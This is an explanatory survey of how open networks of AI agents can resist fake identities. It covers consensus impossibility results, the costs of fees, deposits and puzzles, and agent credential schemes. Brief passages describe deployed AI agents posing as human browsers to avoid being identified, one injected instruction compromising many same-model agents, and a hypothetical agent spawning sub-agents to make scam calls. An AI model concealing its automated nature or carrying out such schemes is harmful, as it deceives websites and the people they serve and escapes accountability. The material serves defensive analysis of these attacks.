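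Computational work is a suitable measure for a ledger, where it hardly matters who adds a valid entry. It is less suitable for opinions, because a reviewer with twice the computing power hasn't had twice the experience of a supplier. Agreement on what a ledger contains also doesn't make its entries independent of each other. The computers that maintain BNB Smart Chain all agree on which ratings its agent registry contains, but 20 reviewers funded by one wallet still appear there as 20 reviewers.

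A network of this kind cannot agree on anything without some scarce resource. The classical theory limits the number of faulty members, but *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2021) points out that no such limit exists where anyone can join under any number of names. In a later paper, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that if identities are free and nothing else limits the attacker, no protocol can guarantee agreement, however small the share of attackers. This holds even if all the parties are known and always online, and messages arrive promptly.

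The proof compares three situations, each with 101 parties and a network that appears to have 200 members. Of these members, 100 report the value 0 and 100 report 1. A correct protocol must make all honest parties give the same answer, and if every party was given the same value, that value must be the answer.

1. A hundred honest parties have the value 0. The last party is an attacker, which was also given 0 but invents 100 members that report 1. The honest parties must answer 0.
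2. Only one honest party, P, has the value 0, and the other 99 have 1. The attacker invents 99 members that report 0 and one that reports 1. P sees exactly what it saw in the first situation, so it answers 0, and the other honest parties must therefore answer 0 as well.
3. Every party was given the value 1, but P now belongs to the attacker and pretends to have 0. The 99 honest parties see what they saw in the second situation, so they answer 0. But the correct answer is 1.

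No protocol can be right in all three cases. At most two of the 101 parties are attackers, and in a larger network their share could be arbitrarily small. The trick depends on one party being able to pose as many. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden cite an earlier result by Khanchandani and Wattenhofer that parties that don't know one another in advance can reach agreement if each has a single identity, all stay online, messages arrive promptly and fewer than a third of the parties are faulty.

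### Degrees of openness

If an attacker can hold only a limited share of some resource, such as computing power or locked-up money ("stake"), what a network can guarantee depends on how much information it has about its members. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden distinguish three degrees of openness, in addition to the permissioned case, which has a fixed list of members. The percentages and fractions in the table are the attacker's share of the resource.

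| Setting | What a protocol can assume about members | Example | If message delays have a known limit | If delays may last for an unknown time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless | Nothing about who is taking part | Bitcoin | Agreement with high probability below 50%, but never with certainty | No agreement |
| Dynamically available | A changing list of identities, of which at least one honest one is online | Ouroboros | Agreement with high probability below 50%, and with certainty if faulty members can only crash or delay messages | No agreement |
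| Quasi-permissionless | A changing list, with every honest identity on it online | Algorand | Agreement with certainty below 50% | Agreement with certainty below one-third |

*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) explains that each setting is strictly easier than the one above it, so anything impossible in one row is also impossible in the rows above. The last row, the quasi-permissionless setting, is still more open than a permissioned network because only members with stake are guaranteed to be active. In a permissioned network, every member is always active, according to *From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2025).

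"Never with certainty" in the first row means that for any protocol without randomness, some sequence of events keeps the honest members from ever finishing. An attacker with a tiny share of the resources can cause this just by delaying messages or crashing. The proof assumes a new group of participants at every step, with at most one faulty member in each group. Whenever the network is about to reach a decision, a faulty newcomer prevents it by holding back a message. Newcomers keep arriving, so the attacker can continue forever without using any fake identities. In the second row, a list of identities with stake at the start limits how many faulty members can ever affect the outcome, and a protocol by Losa and Gafni uses this limit to finish with certainty.

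The "no agreement" entries hold even when every member is honest. Suppose that 100 agents in Europe favour one supplier, 100 in Asia favour another, and the connection between the continents fails. Each group appears to the other to have gone offline. The protocol must work when members are absent, so each group settles on its preferred supplier, and the two decisions conflict. In the quasi-permissionless setting, each group would know that the silent members were still online, so it would wait for them.

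Knowing who is online also makes it possible to identify members who break the protocol. In the quasi-permissionless setting, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden construct a protocol that, if two conflicting results appear, can identify faulty members holding at least a third of the stake. In the more open settings, no protocol can guarantee this once attackers hold half or more of the resource, because a member that stayed silent on purpose looks the same as one that was offline.

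Nieto, Neu and Ren (2025), in *On the Limits of Consensus under Dynamic Availability and Reconfiguration*, analyse another difficulty, which arises when membership changes while many members are offline. Suppose a list has ten members: two honest ones online, one attacker and seven offline. The seven leave without ever coming back online, honest members that stay online replace them, and the attacker later obtains the keys of three who left. The attacker now holds four keys from the old list, while the honest online members hold two, so it can sign a false version of the past that outvotes the true one. A newcomer reading the record can therefore be deceived, even though honest online members always outnumbered the attacker on the list. Nieto and colleagues prove that a stronger condition is necessary and sufficient. For every past list, the honest members who have been online since then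 must outnumber the attackers on it plus any members whose past votes an attacker could now forge.

Ethereum avoids the problem by having newcomers obtain a recent checkpoint of the ledger from a source outside the protocol. Nieto and colleagues object that this is close to circular, because the outside source must already have reached the agreement that the protocol is supposed to produce. The outside source also resembles the hidden authorities that Douceur warned about.

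### Do agent networks meet the conditions?

Agents' computing resources vary more than those of the home computers Douceur had in mind. An agent that uses a model hosted elsewhere needs very little computing power of its own, so a test that admits all honest agents has to be easy. An attacker that wants to pass as 1,000 agents can rent the extra computing power just for the test. If the test lasts a minute, renting 1,000 small servers for that minute uses about 17 machine-hours. The price may or may not deter attackers, but only their budget limits the resources they can use.

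Testing everyone at once is no easier. A program can start an agent for one job and shut it down seconds later, before a network-wide test could begin. If one agent joined every second and each arrival set off a one-minute test of all members, the tests would never stop. A network could admit newcomers once a day instead, but that would exclude short-lived agents. Many longer-lived agents would also miss the test unless their software woke them for it. Most agents on Moltbook, for example, checked the site only every four hours or more.

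The condition on vouchers requires a reliable upper limit on the number of faulty members. A file-sharing network might estimate this limit from experience. But when agents run on the same model, one injected instruction could compromise many of them at once, so a rule that requires ten vouchers may become useless within hours.

The later theory is more useful to agent networks, but only if they have a list backed by something scarce. A registry with free registration doesn't qualify, because an attacker can fill it. Even if each entry required a deposit, the network would still have to know who was online. Most agents registered under ERC-8004 don't list a service, so a protocol that waited for every registered agent would never finish. A small committee whose members lose money when they go offline could come much closer to the quasi-permissionless setting.

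Delays are also a problem, since an agent may be waiting for a slow model or for its principal's approval. A network that has to keep working without its absent members can set a deadline and ignore late answers. This sometimes shuts out honest agents, and if delays are longer than the network was designed for, it can split, as in the example of the two continents. For decisions that all members must agree on, agents can instead use an existing blockchain and accept its assumptions.

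The attack that Nieto and colleagues describe is relevant to any agent network that decides by signed votes, because abandoned agents leave keys behind. They propose that each departing member sign its place over to a successor and delete its private key. Software can do this automatically when an agent shuts down in an orderly way, but not when it crashes or its owner forgets about it. Even an agent that keeps its key may not remain the same agent, because its owner can replace its code or model. Zhang and colleagues note that the classical reputation systems for peer-to-peer networks do not directly address such changes.

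## How far can fees, deposits and computation limit fake identities?

A network can require a fee, deposit or computation for each identity even when it has no way to verify which identities belong to different participants. Under Douceur's lemmas, only an attacker's resources limit how many identities it can create, so the protection depends on how expensive those resources are and how much honest members must commit to pass the same test.

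Suppose a network has 10,000 honest agents with one identity each. An attacker who wants a third of all identities must create 5,000, bringing the total to 15,000. Suppose the attack would earn $20,000, roughly what agents on Base paid one another through x402 each day in August.

### Four ways to charge

The oldest of these methods requires anyone creating an identity to solve a computational puzzle. If each puzzle takes an ordinary machine one minute, 5,000 identities take 83 machine-hours, or five minutes on hardware 1,000 times faster. The attacker can't recover the computing time but still has the machine afterwards.

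With an entry fee of $1 per identity, the attacker pays $5,000, a quarter of what it expects to earn. Honest members together pay $10,000, twice as much. The fee would have to exceed $4 to make the attack unprofitable, and honest members would then pay over $40,000. Because the fee buys a permanent identity, a $1 fee comes to only ten cents a year over ten years.

With a refundable deposit of $100, the attacker must put up $500,000 but gets it back when it leaves. At 5% interest, holding the deposits for a year costs it $25,000, which is more than the attack earns. If it can withdraw after a day, the cost is $68. It may not need the full $500,000, because ratings usually stay on record after the reviewer has left. By moving fourteen deposits to new identities every day, it could create more than 5,000 reviewers in a year. The attacker risks losing the full $500,000 only if the network can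 confiscate deposits.

A network can also allocate votes in proportion to the money each member locks up as stake, instead of giving each identity one vote. If 10,000 honest agents each stake $100, an attacker needs to stake $500,000 to hold a third of the votes, whether under one name or 5,000. Fake identities therefore gain the attacker nothing, but a rich party can openly buy a third of the votes. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020) note in *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* that such a system measures a resource without using it up, and that it works only where everyone can see how much each member holds.

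| Charge | Cost to one honest member | Cost to the attacker | Can the attacker use it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute puzzle | A minute of computing | At most 83 machine-hours | The machine, but not the work |
| $1 entry fee | $1 | $5,000 | No, but the identities last |
| $100 deposit for a year | $5 in interest | $25,000 in interest | Yes, after withdrawal |
| $100 deposit for a day | About 1 cent | $68 | Yes, the next day |
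| $100 deposit for a year, with confiscation | $5 in interest | Up to $500,000 | Not if the network confiscates it |
| $100 stake for a year, with votes by stake | $5 in interest | $25,000 in interest | Yes, under any identity |

These figures are based on the attacker paying separately for each identity, but one payment often covers several. If a phone number costs $1 and can verify five accounts, 5,000 accounts cost $1,000 rather than $5,000. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates from published prices that estimates based on one number per account overstate an attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Tor, an anonymity network of volunteer-run relays, raised its limit from two relays per internet address to eight in 2023. In the paper's model, this cut the cost of capturing a quarter of Tor's hidden-service directories by 8 to 72%, depending on how the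 price of an address compares with that of a relay. If a network charges agents through credit cards or cloud accounts, attackers will probably use each card or account for several identities too.

### The cost of keeping fakes

Networks often hand out votes or free allowances again in every period, so the cost of keeping identities matters as well as the cost of creating them. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, define C(*s*,*T*) as the least new spending that gives an attacker the influence of *s* ordinary members for *T* periods. It has three parts:

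C(*s*,*T*) = C_stock(*s*) + C_flow(*s*,*T*) + *h*(*s*,*T*).

The stock is what the attacker buys at the start, the flow is what it has to spend again later, and *h* is the cost of coordinating everything. Maleki and colleagues prove that lasting influence is cheap if four conditions hold:

- Divisible: the attacker can split the resource among identities as it likes.
- Additive: total influence depends only on the total amount, however the attacker splits it.
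- Reusable: the attacker can use the same resource in the next period without paying again.
- Transferable: the attacker can move the resource from one identity to another.

In the proof, each identity requires an amount *r*, so an attacker with *s* identities buys *sr* at the start and nothing afterwards. The total cost over *T* periods, C(*s*,*T*), is then at most *sr* + *h*(*s*,*T*), where *h*(*s*,*T*) is the cost of coordination. The cost per identity per period is therefore at most *r*/*T* + *h*(*s*,*T*)/*sT*, which approaches zero as *s* and *T* grow, provided that *h*(*s*,*T*) grows more slowly than *sT*. The paper places both mining hardware and stake in this class.

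In the opposite class, each identity receives resources through its own channel. Each channel has a limited capacity per period, which the attacker cannot use for another identity or save for later. Every identity therefore requires at least *r* in every period, so C(*s*,*T*) is at least *rsT*. Maleki and colleagues' examples are secure chips that each support one identity and people who respond in real time, as long as nobody rents them out.

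A network can therefore make costs grow with both size and time only if at least one of the four conditions fails. But the failure of one condition may not be enough. Under quadratic voting, for instance, influence is the square root of the resource, so it isn't additive and the theorem doesn't apply. Yet this rule rewards Sybil attacks, because a member with $100 gets 10 votes under one identity but 100 votes if it splits the money among 100 identities with $1 each.

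One weakness of the theorem is how it counts costs. It sets new spending on a reusable resource to zero after the first period, which leaves out interest on locked money and wear on machines. It also treats a deposit as spent, although the attacker will get it back. In the example, it counts $500,000 in the first year and nothing later, while an accountant would count $25,000 in interest every year. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* uses the accountant's method, so holding stake costs its price multiplied by the interest rate in each period. At 5% interest, *s* deposits of $100 cost 5*sT* dollars over *T* years, which grows with both the number of deposits and time. *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (2026) acknowledges that reusability alone doesn't determine whether stake and computation become cheap at scale, which also depends on a separate assumption about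 what it costs to sustain them. The theorem is still a fair warning about anything an attacker can buy once and keep almost for free, such as an identity with a one-off fee.

*Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) sets a more practical requirement, that C(*s*,*T*) should be at least *sT*/*A*, where C is measured in units of what an honest member spends per period and *A* is the attacker's efficiency advantage. Charging a fee every period would meet this requirement. The paper says many open systems have no way to collect such a fee, but agents that use x402 already have one.

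The paper's own proposal is a calculation whose steps must be done in sequence, so extra processors cannot speed it up. At the start of each period, the network publishes a random number. Every identity must combine it with its own key, run the calculation on the result and answer before a common deadline. Faster processors give an attacker a 2- to 8-fold advantage, and a hypothetical custom chip about 28-fold, compared with a thousand- to ten-million-fold for hash puzzles. With an 8-fold advantage, the attacker in the example would need 625 processors running at once. The paper puts the cost of renting them at less than one cent per identity per month, or under $50 a month for all 5,000. The scheme therefore limits how many fakes a given set of machines can keep active, but it would hardly deter an attacker with $20,000 to gain.

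### Human effort as a resource

Human attention looks like an ideal resource for limiting fake identities, because people can't save it up or give it to two tasks at once. Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026) propose in *Human Challenge Oracle* that every identity should regularly solve a small task within seconds, such as matching distorted images or following a moving target. An attacker who employs *m* people, each able to solve τ tasks per period, can keep at most *m*τ identities active. In a test, 30 volunteers solved 85 to 100% of the tasks, depending on the type, and AI models solved between almost none and 18%.

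The total cost of fake identities can be low even if it grows in proportion to their number. If each identity has to solve one 15-second task a day, at any time, 5,000 identities need about 21 hours of work a day, which three people can do in ordinary shifts. If everyone had to solve the task at the same moment, the attacker would need far more workers, but honest members would also have to be available then.

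The proof also assumes that machines solve a negligible number of tasks, which is wrong if identities are free. At a success rate of 18%, an attacker could register about 27,800 identities, have a model attempt one task for each and expect 5,000 to pass without human help. The models did fail almost all the tasks of two of the four types. But the researchers used ordinary public interfaces, slow responses caused many of the failures, and models have improved a great deal since. Once an agent can do a task, anyone can rent computing power to replace the human effort. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on people remaining better than models at the tasks, and suggest changing the tasks as models catch up.

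Honest members of an agent network are programs too, so their principals would have to solve tasks designed for people on their behalf. A retailer with 200 purchasing agents would have to do this 200 times per period. Someone would also have to set the tasks. *Resource Control in P2P Cryptocurrency Networks* (2018) points out that whoever creates a CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from bots, knows the answer, so a network without a trusted member cannot use CAPTCHAs.

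### Making attackers pay more than honest members

With a flat fee, honest members in the example pay twice as much as the attacker. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) describes a system called Ergo that reverses this during a large attack. A server estimates how often honest members normally join. If that is once a minute, each newcomer has to solve a puzzle whose difficulty is 1 plus the number of identities that joined in the last minute. An attacker that adds *b* identities within a minute has to solve puzzles with a total difficulty of 1 + 2 + … + *b*, or about *b*²/2, while an honest newcomer in that minute solves one puzzle of difficulty about *b* at most. Whenever arrivals and departures exceed one-eleventh of the membership, all members must solve a puzzle of difficulty 1 at the same time, and the server removes those that fail.

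With 10,000 members, 910 arrivals trigger this general test. An attacker that registers 910 identities within a minute spends about 414,500 units. The honest members then spend 10,000 units in total on the test, and the attacker keeps only as many fake identities as it can get through the test at the same time.

Ergo's guarantee is that if the attacker controls at most 1/18 of the resource that the puzzles consume, fakes will, with high probability, always make up less than a sixth of the members. Honest members' total spending per second is then

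O(α⁶β⁴(√(*T*(*J* + 1)) + *J*)),

where *T* now stands for the attacker's spending per second and *J* for the number of honest members joining per second. The O means "up to a constant factor". The factor α limits how much the honest joining rate can change from one epoch to the next, an epoch being the time in which the honest membership changes by three-quarters. The factor β limits how unevenly honest members come and go within an epoch. If both stay small and the attack is large, an attacker that spends 100 times as much raises honest members' costs only about tenfold. In simulations based on four real networks, Ergo cost honest members up to 100 times less than earlier defences.

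There is little room for improvement in systems that charge for entry and retest everyone after a large turnover. *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2019) proves that, for any such system, some attack forces honest participants to spend at least √(*TJ*) + *J*, again up to a constant factor.

Agent networks would have trouble meeting Ergo's assumptions. The attacker must have no more than 1/18 of the total computing power. If there are 10,000 honest members with equal computing power, that limit equals the power of about 588 of them, and an attacker could rent more than that for a single test. Agent networks can also grow in sudden bursts. If the honest joining rate may double from one epoch to the next, α is 2 and the bound is 64 times as high. Members must also have synchronised clocks, and those that are offline during a general test must take the entry test again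 to rejoin. The network also needs a server or an elected committee to run the tests.

### Why short attacks are cheap

Interest builds up slowly, while an attack may take only a day. Budish (2025) argues in *Trust at Scale* that this mismatch puts an economic limit on blockchains, and *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* restates the argument for any resource. Suppose honest members hold *N* units of a resource, each unit costs *c* per period to hold, and the network pays these members a total of *d* per period. People will join until the rewards just cover the costs, so *Nc* = *d*. An attacker that needs *AN* units for *T* periods pays *ANcT*, which equals *AdT*. If the attack earns *V*, the network can deter it only if *d* is greater than *V*/(*AT*).

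In the example, the attacker needs half as many deposits as the honest members hold, so *A* is 1/2. To deter a one-day attack worth $20,000, the network would have to cover $40,000 of interest every day, or $14.6 million a year. Each honest agent would need a deposit of $29,200.

Confiscation offers a way out, because the attacker then loses the deposit itself and not just a day's interest. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* asks when a network can make an attack expensive without harming honest members as well, and proves three results:

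- If honest members may go offline, no protocol can do this once the attacker holds half of the resource, even if messages arrive on time.
- If honest members stay online but messages may be late for an unknown time, no protocol can do it once the attacker holds a third.
- If honest members stay online and delays have a known limit, a protocol based on stake can do it as long as the attacker holds less than two-thirds.

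The first result holds because attackers that deliberately stay silent look like honest members that are offline, so any rule that punishes the attackers would also punish honest members when they are the ones offline. The second result holds because the attacker can sell its stake and leave before the honest members learn of the attack. Deposits must therefore stay locked for longer than the longest possible delay, which may be days or weeks.

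Under the conditions of the third result, the one-day attack could cost the attacker up to $500,000 instead of $68. But the protocol can punish only provable misconduct, such as signing two votes for conflicting results. An unfair rating leaves no such proof, and confiscating deposits for bad work requires some way to check the work.

### Who can afford to join?

A common objection is that charges give influence to the rich and shut out the poor. Gupta and colleagues quote the computer scientist Dahlia Malkhi as saying that proof of stake is "giving power to people who have lots of money". In 2023 a single service, Lido, controlled about 30% of all the money staked on Ethereum, according to *Scarcity Is Not Enough*. Even low charges can be too high for small members. Among the agents on Base whose receipts Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had earned less in total than the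 $1 entry fee. According to Maleki and colleagues, Laurie and Clayton made a similar objection to using puzzles against spam, because spammers had so many hijacked computers that any puzzle hard enough to stop them would also have burdened honest senders.

One reply is that free identities don't make members equal either, because anyone with a script can create enough of them to outvote everyone else. Networks can also choose charges that fall mainly on attackers. Ergo, for example, requires little computation when nobody is attacking. Limiting how many identities can share a phone number or address raises an attacker's costs, but Maleki and colleagues show that it leaves the price unchanged for a member with one identity. An honest member loses only a little interest on a refundable deposit, but must have the money to begin with.

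These replies address exclusion better than influence. A supplier that can afford 5,000 deposits can still give itself 5,000 good ratings. If the network weights ratings by stake, the supplier doesn't need fake identities to gain that influence.

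## How do agents find and recognise one another, and what does an agent's credential prove?

Fees and deposits limit how many identities an attacker can afford, but they give no information about who holds them. Credentials are supposed to provide it. A credential is a signed statement about an identity, and it is only as reliable as the signer's checks. Inside a company, one identity provider can sign everyone's credentials. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that agents in an open network share no such provider.

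### Keys, domains and registries

According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), the simplest way to identify an agent is with a key pair and a trusted party that signs a statement linking the key to the agent. A decentralised identifier (DID), a string that leads to a short document containing the holder's public keys, removes the need for that party. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that the holder can prove by signature that a DID is its own, without asking a central registry. Other parties can then issue verifiable credentials, which are signed claims about the holder, for example that it has passed an audit.

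In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, each agent publishes an agent card at a standard address on its web domain. The card lists the agent's name, skills, network address and login method, and its author can sign it so that readers can detect any changes. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, find that A2A goes no further and leaves decisions about identity and permissions to other protocols. They also note that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, leaves identity out by design. MCP's public registry lists tool servers, not agents. To list a server, publishers must show that they control the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name.

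Web Bot Auth, which an Internet Engineering Task Force working group has been developing, lets ordinary websites recognise agents. An agent's operator publishes a public key on its own domain. The agent signs part of each web request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, and tells the site where to find the key. A site that receives a request in the name of a well-known agent can check the signature. Nobody can reuse that signature on another site.

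An agent name service works like the internet's domain name system and translates an agent's name into an address and a certificate. In the design Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, the name includes the agent's provider, capability and version. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that such services make agents easy to locate but don't tie an agent's actions to a person who is liable for them.

Other proposals add a central registry or a test. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a global registry signs an identity card for every agent:

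AIC = Sign(DID ‖ *K* ‖ *S*).

The signature covers the agent's identifier, its public key *K* and the largest set of permissions *S* it may ever use. The paper compares the registry to the authorities that issue certificates to websites, so the registry is the kind of central authority that Douceur thought large networks needed. *AgentDID* (2026) keeps decentralised identifiers but has issuers test whether an agent runs the language model it claims to run and can use the tools it lists.

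### Credentials that name a principal

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, start from the system behind "log in with" buttons on websites. A user first logs in to an identity provider and registers an agent there. Three signed tokens then accompany the agent:

- The user's ID token, which the provider signs, describes the human user.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent and may include its known limitations.
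- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

A shop that trusts the provider can check all three before it accepts an order. The user can also limit which files the agent can access or how much it can spend. South and colleagues want ordinary software to enforce these limits, because a language model may misread its instructions or obey an attacker's.

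*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system its own ID. An instance is roughly one chat session with its history. The ID could link to past incidents, the company running the instance, and the instances that created it or that it created. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent starts several sub-agents at different companies to make scam calls. The telephone service records each caller's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the scammer could use companies that don't issue IDs, or run the agents privately.

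Government standards are less developed. By April 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper with five areas of work but no implementation guidance. Another US programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, began in February. The European Union requires its member states to provide digital identity wallets, but designed them for citizens.

The last column of this table shows how little many of these credentials do to limit fake identities.

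| Credential | What a valid one proves | What the same party needs for another |
|---|---|---|
| Key pair or DID | Control of a private key | A fraction of a second of computing |
| Signed A2A card | The key's holder wrote the card, and nobody has changed it | Another card on a free subdomain |
| MCP registry entry | Control of an account or domain at the time of publishing | Another server name under the same account |
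| Web Bot Auth signature | The request comes from someone with a key published on a certain domain | Another key on the same domain |
| InterSAGE card | The registry accepted this key and these permissions | Another registration |
| AgentDID credentials | The agent passed tests of its model and tools | Another test of the same model |
| Delegation token | A user account authorised this agent for a stated purpose and period | Another token, or another email account |

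None of these credentials proves anything about an agent's conduct. Otsuka and colleagues add that a model can produce different outputs from the same input, so even a correct description of an agent can't guarantee what it will do next.

### Why valid credentials don't show distinctness

An attacker who buys one web domain can create 5,000 subdomains at no extra cost, each with its own agent card, key and valid signature. Checking every card would reveal nothing wrong. A verifier could group the cards by domain and count them as one party, but an honest hosting company may also run 5,000 customers' agents on subdomains of a single domain. Grouping would then count unrelated customers as one party, just as grouping wallets by their first funder can. The attacker could also spread its agents over many domains. As *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed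 AI agents* observes, domain registrars become the central parties in such a system, and they sell domains to anyone who pays.

Delegation tokens have the same weakness at the level of the user who delegates. South and colleagues would let a token rest on an email account or on a stronger form of identification. With email, one person who opens a thousand accounts can authorise a thousand agents, each with a valid chain of signatures. Instance IDs multiply identities by design, so a user who opens 50 chat sessions gets 50 IDs. These IDs help trace an incident to a particular session, but they can't be used to count votes.

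A credential for a model doesn't help count agents, because unconnected agents often run the same model. Otsuka and colleagues think that only a link to particular hardware could guarantee that an instance is unique. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 Ethereum standards and proposals that affect agents and found that no current standard guarantees that agents can be counted as distinct entities.

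### The agent behind a key can change

An owner can replace the code or model behind a key, so the key's good track record may come from an agent that no longer exists. In AgentDID, for example, every agent has one key pair for daily work and another for administration, and the administrative keys can change the address where others reach it. An owner could pass the model test and then point the address to a cheaper or malicious model.

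InterSAGE is designed to prevent this by deriving the agent's identifier from its developer, its code package and the setting in which it runs. Changing the code should therefore change the identifier, but this works only if someone checks which code is running. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) notes that agents on blockchains today keep their identity in a wrapper outside the computation. It proposes calculating a neural network's weights from the agent's private key and having the blockchain check the match at every step. The blockchain would then reject a different model under the same key. However, the owner could still sell the key, and the buyer would get the matching model with it.

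Some systems make identities easy to sell. *TessIndex* (2026), a proposed registry for agents that trade, and ERC-8004 both store identities as blockchain tokens in a standard format that normally lets owners transfer them. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 good ratings and its owner sells the token to a fraudster. Every signature remains valid, and the ratings now apply to the fraudster's agent. A ban on transfers would not stop such sales, because the seller could hand over the private key instead. It might make them harder to detect, since a token transfer leaves a public record and a copied key does not. Anyone checking an agent's ratings could use the token's public record to discount those given before the last transfer.

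Owners can also lend an identity to others. Chan and colleagues suggest that fear of lasting damage to the identity's reputation may deter owners, but they compare lending to adults buying alcohol for minors, which is hard to track. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, and only 21.9% give agents their own identities. When agents share a key, the log of one identity may contain the actions of many agents.

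### Binding every agent to a principal

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) defines identity binding as checking someone's identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. Reid and colleagues propose binding each agent to its principal so that others can see which agents share a principal. In their example of identities A, B and C, which all praise D, a reader would see that the same party controls all four. Binding would also let the retailer keep its 200 purchasing agents while a rating system counted them as one customer.

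Using the same label everywhere would greatly reduce privacy. A person might use separate agents to shop, look for a job and ask about an illness, and companies could use the shared label to combine their records. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, which let companies follow people from one website to another. They add that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an agent, and that services might rank users or turn them away unfairly.

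But the link doesn't have to be public. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a national system in China that hides the principal from businesses. Its operators had scheduled the launch for the third quarter of 2026, and the paper contains no measurements from use. The process works as follows:

1. A person proves who they are, including by a face check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security.
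2. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number but not the person's name.
3. The center issues the person a DID and links each of their agents' public keys to it.
4. Each agent receives a credential showing that it belongs to a verified principal, without naming the principal.

To trace an agent, a legal authority must get the reference number from the center and then the name from the ministry. Neither body can do it alone. He and colleagues, who work for organisations involved in the system, acknowledge that nothing mathematical prevents the state from compelling both. In an alternative design, several parties each hold part of a secret, and a minimum number of them must combine their parts to identify the principal. This protects better against abuse, though He and colleagues expect the state would appoint those parties too.

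For Sybil attacks, it matters who can see that two agents have the same principal. In the Chinese system, the State Information Center can, because all of a person's agents share one reference number, and this provides accountability. Businesses don't receive that number. If a credential also leaves out the person's DID, a shop with 200 valid credentials can't tell whether they belong to one person or 200. Reference numbers that differ from service to service could preserve accountability and also let each service count distinct principals. Each rating site would receive one stable code per principal, and two sites could not match their codes.

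People can also act as fronts. The Chinese system checks a person's face only once, so someone who rents out their identity can add more agents without another check, a weakness that He and colleagues admit. Sub-agents may use their parent agent's key, so a trace identifies the whole group, not the agent that acted. Participation is voluntary, and a foreign service may have no reason to trust the ministry's checks. Agent networks will split, He and colleagues predict, between countries whose courts control such tracing and those whose courts don't.

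The principal must also be someone a court can hold responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that the proposals by South, Chan and their colleagues link agents to users or deployers by technical means. A user account is not itself a legal person. Companies are, but a fraudster can register a hundred of them just as they can a hundred accounts, although companies usually cost more.

### Bots posing as agents, and agents posing as people

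Websites already struggle to tell even whether a visitor is the agent it claims to be. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports data from Cequence, which sells bot protection. During one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits that claimed to come from a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error, because attackers were testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. There were about one and a half times as many of these visits as genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes another attacker that posed as 32 AI bots while searching for credentials.

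Genuine agents also pass themselves off as people. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic reached a telecoms company. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The traffic appeared to come from an ordinary desktop browser while it signed in, checked bills and put devices into shopping carts. A browser update revealed that the traffic was automated, because about 98% of it switched to the new version within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all its browsers together. The company's customers took about two weeks to switch.

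A simultaneous update, like a shared first funder, is evidence of common control. But it points to the company that operates the agents, not to their principals, who may be thousands of separate customers. A website that counted by operator would treat all those customers as one person.

Arkose Labs, which also sells protection against bots, found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate between July and September disclosed no verified identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). One of these agents, Meta's Muse, appears to websites as the Chrome browser. Both vendors benefit from concern about bots, and Arkose itself decided which sessions were legitimate. The 97.7% is probably still close to the truth for the sites Arkose protects, since a missing signature is easy to detect and nearly every session lacked one.

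Web Bot Auth could stop the first kind of impersonation. If an agent's real operator signs every request, a site can reject unsigned visitors that use the agent's name. It doesn't help with agents that never identify themselves, which they may avoid because sites that distrust automation may block them. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions from another agent, Instinct, as medium or high risk because the agent used techniques common among attackers, though Arkose linked none of the sessions to an attack. Chan and colleagues suggest that services should admit AI systems without IDs but could limit how fast they act. The limit would give agents a reason to identify themselves without shutting out those that can't.

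### Finding agents without a central directory

An agent has to find a partner before it can check the partner's credentials. A2A cards are on known web domains, MCP's registry runs on a central server, and ERC-8004 uses blockchains. Networks designed to avoid relying on a central directory often use a distributed hash table (DHT), which divides a directory among all the members.

In Kademlia, the most widely used design, every member computer (node) has a long number as its identifier. Kademlia hashes a record's name to get a number of the same length, called the record's key, and stores the record on the nodes whose identifiers are nearest to that key. It measures the distance between two numbers by comparing them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and reading the result as a binary number. The distance from 1011 to 1010 is 0001, or 1, and the distance from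 1011 to 0011 is 1000, or 8.

Each node keeps a list of contacts, with many nearby nodes and a few distant ones. To find a record, it queries the contact nearest to the key, which returns nodes that are nearer still, and so on. Each step at least halves the remaining distance, so a search in a network of a million nodes takes about 20 steps, and usually fewer.

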